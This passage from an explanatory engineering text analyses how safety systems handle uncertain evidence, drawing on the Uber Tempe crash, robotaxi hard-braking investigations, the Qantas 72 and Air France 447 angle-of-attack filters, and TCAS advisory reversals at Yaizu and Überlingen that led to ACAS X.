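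Each safeguard relied on another one working, and for a designer that matters more than the order of blame. Hard braking at the last moment could make up for the software misjudging Herzberg's path, and a watchful operator could make up for the software not braking. Uber had installed a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with several changes:

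- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and uses them along with the label to predict a path.
- It treats crossing away from a crosswalk as something that a pedestrian might do.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if that will only soften a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the same limit of 7 metres per second squared on braking, this moves the deadline for stopping from 20 metres per second from 2.1 seconds to about 1.6.
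- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before that point and avoided her.

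This was the company's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had been studying for months, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case. It also combined several improvements. The new software labelled Herzberg correctly from early on, so we can't tell from the simulation whether keeping the history would have been enough if the labels had kept changing. Feeding the original sequence of labels into the new path prediction would test that more directly.

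Another developer has since bought Uber's unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### Injuries from needless braking

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car perform extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The fear was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, but they show that a rear-end collision was the most likely result if a car stopped without warning.

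Later investigations of other companies' cars give more direct evidence. In December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, counts 7,632 hard-braking events and concludes that Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. The count of hard-braking events includes every stop above a certain rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

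Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) covers all 1,194 of its cars in the United States and describes unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind. In some cases the software mispredicted what the follower would do or reacted wrongly to something ahead. In others the follower was too close for the sensors to measure precisely. Cruise had told the regulator, NHTSA, that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It filed the recall to close the investigation, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion.

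NHTSA opened a similar investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024 after two motorcycle crashes four days apart. In the first, in Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In the second, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car, whose software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of which involved injuries, partly to the cars' braking. Zoox recalled the software for 258 vehicles in March 2025, though it had argued that such situations were too rare and too mild to count as a safety defect.

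Needless braking can also hurt the people inside. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) reports that federal workplace-safety records contain more than 20 injuries from Waymo and Zoox, including sprains, back pain and whiplash. Many came from hard braking or sudden changes of direction. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers reported that their cars had braked for debris that was not there. Both companies replied that their cars had driven millions of test miles, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. The records don't separate needless stops from justified ones, so they don't show how often a false alarm causes an injury.

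The Cruise figures of four injury crashes in 7,632 hard stops, or about one in 1,900, allow a very rough comparison with the harm from not braking. If failing to brake for a real pedestrian always caused an injury, and all injuries were equally bad, the one-shot rule from the first section would favour braking whenever the probability of a real hazard was above about 0.05%. The true threshold could be higher, because many of those stops were probably gentler than an emergency stop at 45 mph, or lower, because being hit at 39 mph is usually far worse than whiplash.

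Even with a low threshold for each decision, a company can't tolerate frequent false alarms. If a car braked hard for nothing once an hour, the same injury rate would mean an injury about every 1,900 hours, or 80 days of continuous driving. A fleet of 40 cars, the size of Uber's in Tempe, would injure someone about every two days if it drove continuously. A hold does prevent some of these false alarms, but it gives up protection in real emergencies.

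Cruise and Zoox both dealt with the problem by updating their software, and Cruise lists improvements to perception, prediction and planning. Fewer false alarms in the first place means that a car can act on the ones it has. The crashes with motorcycles and cyclists also suggest a change to the decision rule. The harm from a needless stop depends on what is behind the car, so the cost of a false alarm should be higher when someone is following closely and much lower when the road behind is empty. A fixed hold of one second is the same in both cases. (The NTSB's timeline mentions nothing behind the Uber car, and the design gave the system no reason to check.)

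Uber first shortened the suppression hold to less than a second, watched for an effect, and then removed it. It told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased. This was encouraging, but the tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and Uber had also improved the rest of the software. If the software first detects an object 50 metres ahead, a car at 25 mph has about 3.5 seconds to track it before it has to brake, even with the new limit on jerk. At 45 mph it has about 0.9 seconds. At the lower speed, most false alarms would have time to clear up before the car had to brake, with or without a hold, so Uber's result does not show how often the car would have braked for nothing at the speed of the Tempe crash.

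## Qantas 72 and Air France 447: airliner computers that filtered suspect readings

The Tempe car's software held back an action for one second. The flight control computers of the Airbus A330, a long-range airliner, held back sensor readings that looked wrong and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds instead. On 7 October 2008, a false reading got past this filter and put a Qantas A330 into a sudden dive. Less than eight months later, an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic. Its stall warning had stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because another filter had classed the readings the warning relied on as invalid.

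### Three sensors for one angle

Both accidents involved the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft falling steeply with its nose slightly up has a very large angle of attack, because the air comes from below. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond that point, the flow over the wing breaks up, lift drops and the aircraft *stalls*. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle.

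According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the Qantas accident, an A330 usually cruises at an angle of attack of 2° or 3°. In normal operation, its computers prevent a stall by lowering the nose when the angle gets too high, even if the pilot is pulling back. A falsely high reading can therefore make them lower the nose when there is no danger of a stall, and a falsely low one can keep them from responding to a real stall.

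The angle of attack is measured by three small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow, each connected to its own data unit. For most quantities, the computers use the median (the middle value) from the three units, so a single wild value has no effect. The median works less well for the angle of attack because one vane is on the left of the aircraft and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and then the median is wrong too. Camera frames that share a shadow cause the same problem.

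Airbus ran into this problem in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, the A330's four-engined counterpart. The software rejected the data unit of the left-hand vane, even though it was the correct one. The redesigned software for both aircraft averaged the readings from the left-hand vane and one right-hand vane, used the third vane for checking, and added the 1.2-second hold.

### How a second spike passed as true

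Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 315 people on board, when one of its data units began mixing false values with correct ones. The unit was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The angle of attack it reported from the left-hand vane kept jumping from about 2° to 50.6° and back, and the unit marked these spikes as valid.

The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. Their filter had four steps:

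1. If either of the two readings used for the average differed from the median by more than a set amount, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If any of the three readings stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the hold ended, they used the average of the two current readings once, without checking it against the third reading or limiting how far it could jump.
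4. They then went back to ordinary averaging, with a limit on how fast the result could change.

These steps could handle a single fault of any length. If the fault lasted, step 2 removed the data unit 0.2 seconds before the hold ended, and if it was brief, the reading was back to normal by then. Step 3 therefore accepted the value from any unit still in use at the end of the hold. This failed when two short spikes came in succession and the second was present as the hold ended, at 1.2 seconds.

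The next table follows an Airbus simulation that reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose.

| Time since the first spike began | Left reading | Right reading | Value in use | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Ordinary averaging |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The hold begins |
| Under 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends before step 2 applies |
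| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | The hold ends during a second spike |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° | Averaging continues with the false reading |
| After 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° | The limit on the rate of change slows the correction |

The limit on the rate of change, which was there to stop sudden jumps, made things worse. Step 3 bypassed it as the value rose, and the limit then delayed the return to the correct value. As a result, 0.4 seconds of false data after the hold produced a nose-down command that lasted about 1.8 seconds. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost at once, but this had no effect until the command ended. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds.

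The other two data units were working normally, so the computers had the correct value available throughout, and the median at the end of the hold was still about 2.3°. A larger error would have done less harm. A spike of 58° would have pushed the value in use above 30°, and the computers would have switched to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The elevators would then have moved by about 6° instead of 10°.

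A second, milder dive followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. Airbus could reproduce it only with at least four spikes and two holds, and with the computers switching to the backup mode partway through.

### The injuries and the odds

The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve of them seriously, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

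The ATSB knew of no other false dive like this one in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate was within the certification limit for an effect this severe, which is about one in 10 million flight hours. The data unit's fault had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of operation.

However, the pattern of spikes was rare mainly because the fault was rare. Once the fault had started, a hold could easily end during a spike. The flight recorder sampled the angle of attack once a second, and 29 of the roughly 720 samples in the twelve minutes after the first spike, or about 4%, showed the false value of 50.6°. If the spikes came at random, each hold had about the same chance of ending during one. The crew heard at least ten brief, false stall warnings in the two minutes before the first dive, which suggests about five holds a minute, or 60 in twelve minutes.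 That gives an expected two or three false dives, and there were two.

This estimate is rough, because the spikes may not have been random. The same unit had the same fault on a flight in 2006, and false stall warnings continued for 30 minutes without a dive. The spikes on that flight may have been less frequent, or their timing luckier.

Those ten warnings also show that the filter kept no record of earlier spikes, so the computers handled each one as if it were the first. They would reject a unit for a single error lasting more than a second, but not for dozens of shorter ones. A simple count of recent spikes could have exposed the faulty unit well before the first dive.

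### Why Airbus missed the flaw, and how it fixed it

When Airbus assessed the new filter in the early 1990s, it considered spikes from a single data unit and concluded that no single unit could cause a false dive. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had never seen more than a very small number on one flight. The ATSB thinks that engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically checked how the filter responded to every kind of input, especially when the filter switched modes.

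Such a check could have been small for this filter. The hold lasted for 30 comparisons, so starting a second spike at each of them would have taken only 30 test runs for each length of spike. This is much easier to see after the accident, and the ATSB accepts that checking an entire flight control system this way would be far harder.

Airbus first told crews to switch off any data unit that showed signs of the fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault in December 2008, the crew turned off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, and the plane did not dive.

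The permanent fix removed the hold. The new software still averages the same two readings, but it checks more thoroughly that all three are consistent. If a reading keeps oscillating, the software rejects the data unit that produced it for the rest of the flight, which also stops that unit from triggering false stall warnings. Airbus reviewed the filters for other measurements and found weaknesses in several, but these mattered only if one of the three data units was already unavailable.

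### Air France 447: a warning that stopped during a stall

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. All 228 people on board died. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the *Pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed, and then began to fall.

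| Time (UTC) | Stall warning | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 2:10:05 | Sounds briefly, twice | The autopilot disconnects and the co-pilot pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:51 | Starts to sound continuously | The angle of attack is about 6° and rising |
| About 2:11:45 | Stops | The angle is above 40° and the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| Soon after 2:12:17 | Starts again | The co-pilot has pushed the nose down, and the angle is smaller but still above 35° |
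| 2:14:28 | – | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The stall warning stopped because the computers treated every angle-of-attack reading as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots (about 110 km/h), and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. A vane needs enough airflow to line up with. In slower air, such as during taxiing, it can point almost anywhere, and a warning based on it would often be false. The BEA says the rule was meant in particular to prevent such warnings.

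But the rule relied on the measured speed, and Pitot probes read too low when the air reaches them from far below. The aircraft was moving much faster than they indicated. At the end of the recording, it was travelling at 107 knots over the ground and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, its speed through the air was therefore about 150 knots. An A330 cannot fly at 60 knots, so the low readings that silenced the warning in flight were a sign that the probes were wrong, the aircraft was stalled, or both.

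The rule also gave the pilots misleading feedback. While the nose was held up, the measured speeds stayed low and the warning stayed silent. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. Someone who didn't know about the 60-knot rule could think that lowering the nose had caused the stall. The pilots could not check, because the A330 did not show them the angle of attack.

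A silent stall warning is reassuring only if it would have sounded in a stall. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that the aircraft is stalled, and a working warning sounds in 99% of stalls and 1% of other situations. Silence then lowers the probability of a stall to 1%. If the warning cannot sound at all, its silence gives no information, and the probability should stay at 50%. When the warning was silent on flight 447, the pilots had no indication of whether it could sound.

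### How much the silence mattered

The BEA's summary of the accident sequence lists six events:

- The measured speeds became inconsistent.
- The pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path.
- The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the correct procedure.
- The pilot who was not flying noticed the deviation late, and the one who was flying did not correct it enough.
- The crew did not recognise the approaching stall.
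- They did not diagnose the stall once it had happened, and so did nothing that could have ended it.

This list does not include the interruption of the stall warning as a separate event. The interruption cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it stopped. But it may have made the last failure on the list more likely by confusing the pilots just as one of them tried lowering the nose.

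An uninterrupted warning might not have saved them, though. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning. In the Flight Safety Foundation's account, they either thought it was false or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that they were flying too fast.

The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to respond to alarms, especially rare or unreliable ones. It also compared crew reports from 17 similar incidents. The crews had noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the situation. Engineers have good reason to filter out false warnings, because each one can make pilots less likely to respond to a real one.

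The BEA made 41 recommendations. In one, quoted on a pilots' forum by Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), it asked the European Aviation Safety Agency to require a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low. The magazine Flying lists this review alongside better training and clearer flight instruments. A European certification rule quoted in the same forum discussion requires a stall warning, once started, to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about the value at which the warning began.

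### Would a longer hold have helped?

The Qantas filter was meant to guard against brief spikes and errors shared by the two right-hand vanes. It kept an old value and then accepted a false one, and the aircraft dived on a false alarm. The Air France filter was meant to reject readings that are meaningless in slow air. It discarded readings that showed a real stall, so the stall warning went silent, as it would in safe flight, and the system missed the stall.

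A longer hold would have done little to protect Qantas 72. If spikes come at random and are present 4% of the time, a hold has a 4% chance of ending during one, whether it lasts 1.2 seconds or 3. With five spikes a minute, a 3-second hold would reduce the number of holds, and so the number of false dives, by only about an eighth. The computers would also be using older information, and Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest they could safely do so during rapid manoeuvres. The BEA puts the margin between the normal angle of attack and the stall warning at about 1.5° in fast cruise, so the angle could reach the warning threshold while the computers were still using the old value.

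The computers could instead have restarted the hold if a spike was present when it ended. This would have prevented the dives, but a unit that kept producing spikes could have kept an old value in use for much longer. Airbus had designed the filter to take a fresh value between holds. Checking that fresh value against the median would have been safer, although it would have brought back some of the 1991 problem whenever both right-hand vanes were wrong.

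Another possibility is to delay the action instead of the information, using an on-delay as described in the section on hysteresis. The A330 already did this below 500 feet, where a false dive would be most dangerous. There, its main stall protection acted only if the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds. The computers would reject a faulty unit after one second, so short spikes could not trigger the protection. The same delay at cruising height, applied to all the automatic nose-down commands, would narrowly have prevented the first Qantas dive, in which the value in use stayed too high for 1.8 seconds. It might not have prevented the second, in which the pilots had no control for about 2.8 seconds. It would also have made the automatic protection start two seconds later in a real stall.

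The ATSB mentions range checks and limits on the rate of change as other ways the designers could have avoided the flaw. A range check that rejected every angle above 30° would have blocked the 50.6° spikes. But on Air France 447, the true angle stayed above 35° for more than two minutes, so the same check on the stall warning would have silenced it. A limit on the rate of change separates the two cases much better. The Qantas reading jumped by 48° in a fraction of a second, while the Air France reading took most of a minute to rise from 6° to over 40°. A sensor that drifted slowly would still pass this test, so the computers would also need to keep comparing the three readings.

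### Would a latched warning have helped?

A latch would have kept the stall warning sounding on Air France 447 until the crew reset it, but on Qantas 72 it would have turned the first brief false warning into a continuous one. After a reset, the next spike would have set it off again. The crew already found the constant alerts a serious distraction, and a pilot who obeyed the warning would have pushed the nose down for no reason.

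A better rule is to let only valid readings start or stop the warning. On Qantas 72, each false warning would still have ended as soon as the unit sent a correct reading of about 2°. On Air France 447, the warning would have continued when the readings became invalid, so the co-pilot would not have seemed to bring it back by lowering the nose.

This rule could create two problems. If the stall warning was sounding when the aircraft touched down, it might continue after the speed fell below 60 knots, because there would be no valid reading to stop it. A sensor on the landing gear could end the warning. If all three readings became invalid in flight just after a false warning had started, the crew would need a way to silence it. The cockpit should then display a message that stall warning is unavailable, so that the pilots do not assume from the silence that the aircraft is safe.

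## Aircraft collision avoidance: when to reverse an instruction already given

The A330's computers had to judge whether a sensor reading was true. An airliner's collision avoidance system must also allow for a crew that may already be acting on its last instruction when new evidence arrives. If two aircraft are at risk of colliding, the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS) tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If one crew then goes the wrong way, the best remaining option may be to swap the two instructions. TCAS did not swap them in a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, or in a collision over southern Germany in July 2002.

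### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with the aircraft's height, and uses the time each reply takes to calculate how far away the aircraft is. It then estimates the time until the closest approach by extending its own aircraft's flight path and the other's in a straight line.

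Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction about climbing or descending but never about turning.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses whether to tell a pilot to climb or descend. It calculates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A typical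 first advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can later strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it or reverse it.

When two aircraft are at the same height, it initially makes no difference which one climbs and which descends. Once they have started to move, reversing those directions means they will pass closer together. The table shows how far apart two such aircraft would pass if TCAS issued its advisories 35 seconds beforehand, assuming the standard response.

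| | Both crews follow their advisories | One crew goes the wrong way from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 1,420 feet | 0 feet |
| Reversal after 15 seconds | 230 feet | 600 feet |

In the first column, a reversal wastes most of the separation. Each aircraft continues in the old direction for five seconds, takes another six to change direction, and has less than nine seconds left to fly in the new one. In the second column, the same reversal prevents a collision. The new instruction also matches what the crew that went the wrong way is already doing, so only one aircraft has to change direction. Whether TCAS should reverse therefore depends mainly on the probability that the other crew is disobeying.

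### Japan, 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing out of Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 people, was cruising at 37,000 feet across its path. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission used the aircraft's recorders and the control centre's recordings to reconstruct what followed.

A trainee controller confused the two flights and told the 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend. About two seconds after that transmission ended, TCAS instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747 was still climbing through about 37,100 feet, but its captain had already reduced power to begin the descent.

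The captain could see the DC-10 and decided to keep descending, not knowing that its crew had been told to descend too. The captain later told investigators that raising the nose with so little thrust might have stalled the aircraft, and that the controller had seemed to be managing the whole traffic situation. Switching manoeuvres partway through has the same disadvantage for a person as it does for TCAS.

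Both aircraft began descending at 15:54:43. Six seconds later, TCAS told the DC-10's crew to descend faster. The trainee's supervisor took over the radio and told "Japan Air 957" to descend, but there was no such flight in the area. The supervisor then told the 747 to climb, but its crew did not respond. For the last 20 seconds before the aircraft passed each other, their recorded heights stayed within about 200 feet of each other.

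At the last moment, the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's pilots pushed the nose down further. The aircraft passed about 130 feet apart, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) in the ACAS II Bulletin from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

The ACAS II Bulletin says that if the 747 had followed its first advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft passed. The investigators found that pilots at high speed and high altitude can rarely judge another aircraft's movement correctly by eye until the other aircraft is very close. Both aircraft had TCAS version 6.04a, which could not reverse an advisory in this kind of encounter.

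The Japanese investigators recommended that international rules state explicitly that pilots should comply with an advisory and that manoeuvring against one is dangerous. Their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after a collision in which a crew had manoeuvred against an advisory.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was carrying two from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on tracks that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger two minutes before the collision, could not get through.

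| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | – |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend as TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend" |
| 34 | – | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | – |
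| 22 | – | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | – | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb" | – |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The aircraft's operations manual was little help, since it prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions.

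TCAS had only a slight basis for choosing which aircraft should descend. It measured the 757 as one or two 25-foot steps lower than the Tupolev, and its logic avoids making flight paths cross, so it sent the 757 down. If the Tupolev had been the slightly lower aircraft, TCAS would probably have instructed its crew to descend, as the controller did.

### Why TCAS did not reverse

The aircraft had version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse an advisory if four conditions held:

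- The new directions had to give a larger predicted separation than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. At Überlingen, this meant that the Tupolev had to be more than 100 feet below the 757.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

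The BFU explains that these conditions were meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less. The two time limits allowed a reversal between 27 and 4 seconds before the collision, but the BFU found that the conditions were never all met at once.

Adding up the vertical speeds stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer gives a rough estimate of how close the aircraft came to meeting the height condition. The Tupolev appears to have dropped below the 757 about 28 seconds before the collision and to have been about 75 feet below it 14 seconds later. The 757, now obeying the instruction to descend faster, then caught up with it. These figures could be wrong by tens of feet, because the recorded speeds lag behind the real ones and the starting heights are uncertain, but the BFU confirms that the stronger descent reduced the gap.

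By the same arithmetic, if the 757 had continued to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, it would have passed about 250 feet above the Tupolev. The height difference would probably also have exceeded 100 feet in time for TCAS to reverse its instructions. The 757's crew could not have known this, and they correctly followed TCAS when it strengthened its instruction to descend, which only made sense if the Tupolev climbed.

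The height condition was also slow to detect the problem. Nine seconds after the first advisory, a crew responding in the standard way would have been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, but the Tupolev was descending at about 1,100. Its vertical speed was already strong evidence that its crew was not complying, although it had moved only a few feet below the 757. If TCAS had reversed the advisories 22 seconds before the collision, instead of telling the 757 to descend faster, a standard response from the 757 would have separated the aircraft by about 900 feet.

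### What version 7.1 changed

Before the accident, engineers had already developed CP 112, a change to the reversal logic. Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with this change and found that TCAS would have reversed the advisories. The aircraft would have passed far enough apart if the 757's crew had followed the new instruction.

TCAS version 7.1 includes a later form of this change. It can detect when two aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction and staying close in height, then reverse the advisory of the crew that is obeying. The ACAS II Bulletin says version 7.1 can reverse advisories in encounters like the one in Japan. Version 7 might not have reversed the advisory there, because the 747 was not clearly more than 100 feet below the DC-10 until the last second or two.

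The authorities also changed the rules for pilots, who must now follow an advisory even if a controller says the opposite. The BFU had recommended this three months after the collision, and it later recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically. Pilots need a fixed order of priority because neither crew can see what the other has been told. The 757's captain could rely on the Tupolev climbing only if its crew put TCAS ahead of the controller.

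The change in logic covers only one pattern. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS needs a different design to cope with unexpected behaviour in general, because its rules are written for a standard pilot response and radar recordings show that pilots often respond differently.

### ACAS X: choosing from a table

Their proposed successor is the *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (ACAS X), which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began developing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, January 2010) is an early report on the method.

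The belief state of ACAS X is a probability distribution over the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The system updates it once a second, using models of sensor errors and of how aircraft and pilots behave. It then uses the distribution to look up the best action in a table. That action may be to issue no advisory.

A computer calculates the table in advance by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision, as in the section on optimal stopping. The calculation covers up to ten million combinations of position, speed and other details. In 2012 it took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The designers set a large penalty for a near-collision, a small one for an advisory, and further penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory.

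This means ACAS X does not need a rule against issuing an advisory too late. In a simplified version of the calculation, the best action with less than five seconds left is to do nothing. A crew that takes five seconds to respond could not use the advisory, so issuing it would add a penalty without helping to prevent a collision.

### How a price on reversals produces persistence

A small example shows how such a cost can replace a fixed waiting time. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let a collision cost 1 and a reversal cost 0.01, and let p be the probability that the other crew is going the wrong way. Suppose the chances of a collision are as follows:

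| | Other crew is obeying | Other crew is going the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present directions | 0% | 30% |
| Reverse them | 5% | 1% |

Then:

expected cost of keeping = 0.30p

expected cost of reversing = 0.01 + 0.05(1 − p) + 0.01p

Reversing is better when p is above 17.6%. If reversing carried no penalty, the threshold would be 14.7%. Once the system has reversed, returning to the original directions would be worthwhile only if p fell below 11.8%, assuming the chances in the table stayed the same. Between 11.8% and 17.6%, the system keeps whichever directions it gave last. This is hysteresis produced by a switching cost, as in Dixit's market example. In a real encounter the gap would be wider, because a second reversal leaves less time to gain separation.

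The system reverses its instruction sooner when the evidence is stronger. Suppose it starts with a 2% probability that the other crew is going the wrong way. If each second brings a reading that is three times as likely from a disobedient crew as from an obedient one, that probability rises to 6%, 16% and then 36%, so the system reverses after three seconds. If the readings are only 1.5 times as likely, it reverses after six seconds. A single reading that is 15 times as likely is enough. Version 7 of TCAS would have waited at least nine seconds in all three cases.

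Unlike the full calculation, the example leaves out the time remaining and the value of waiting for one more reading. Near the end of an encounter, a reversal is less likely to prevent a collision because it has too little time to work, so the calculation no longer favors it. The four-second limit in version 7 also prevented late reversals, but it was fixed for every encounter.

A penalty for strengthening an instruction works in a similar way. At Überlingen, TCAS told the 757 to descend faster because the predicted separation was not growing. The Tupolev might have been slow to climb, in which case a faster descent would help, or it might not have been going to climb at all, in which case a reversal would help. A system that accounted for both explanations would have compared the two instructions.

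### Does the new system perform better?

Kochenderfer and colleagues report that simulations based on recorded radar data showed significant improvements in both safety and everyday operation. The operational improvement matters because, according to FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014), TCAS works as intended but issues alerts during many normal, safe operations. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected unnecessary alerts to increase as satellite navigation allowed aircraft to fly closer together, until TCAS alerted too often to be useful.

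The supporting evidence has to come from simulation because real collisions are too rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet airliners at about one in 100 million flight hours. Researchers use *encounter models*, which generate large numbers of artificial near-collisions from statistics on real flights. According to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), two earlier models drew on 1,683 and 2,387 recorded encounters, while Lincoln Laboratory's drew on 427,367 from 134 radar sites.

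The larger sample makes the simulations more believable, but the main objection remains that if designers use the same assumptions to calculate a table and to test it, the test will not reveal what those assumptions leave out. For example, if the model treats each pilot's response as independent of the other's, it will underestimate the likelihood of situations like the one in Japan, where one controller's mistake and the sight of the other aircraft influenced both crews at once. Tests on encounters from another region, or from real incidents, are more convincing because designers did not use those encounters to build the table.

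The penalties are also assumptions. In the example above, raising the penalty for a reversal from 0.01 to 0.04 moves the threshold for reversing from 18% to 26%, and the threshold for returning from 12% to 3%. Nobody can measure the true penalty for a reversal, because it partly represents a loss of trust among pilots. Designers can try several values, count the collisions and reversals in simulation, and choose a combination that regulators and pilots accept. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the older system's logic as difficult to modify. With ACAS X, engineers can change a penalty and calculate a new table without rewriting the software that reads it.

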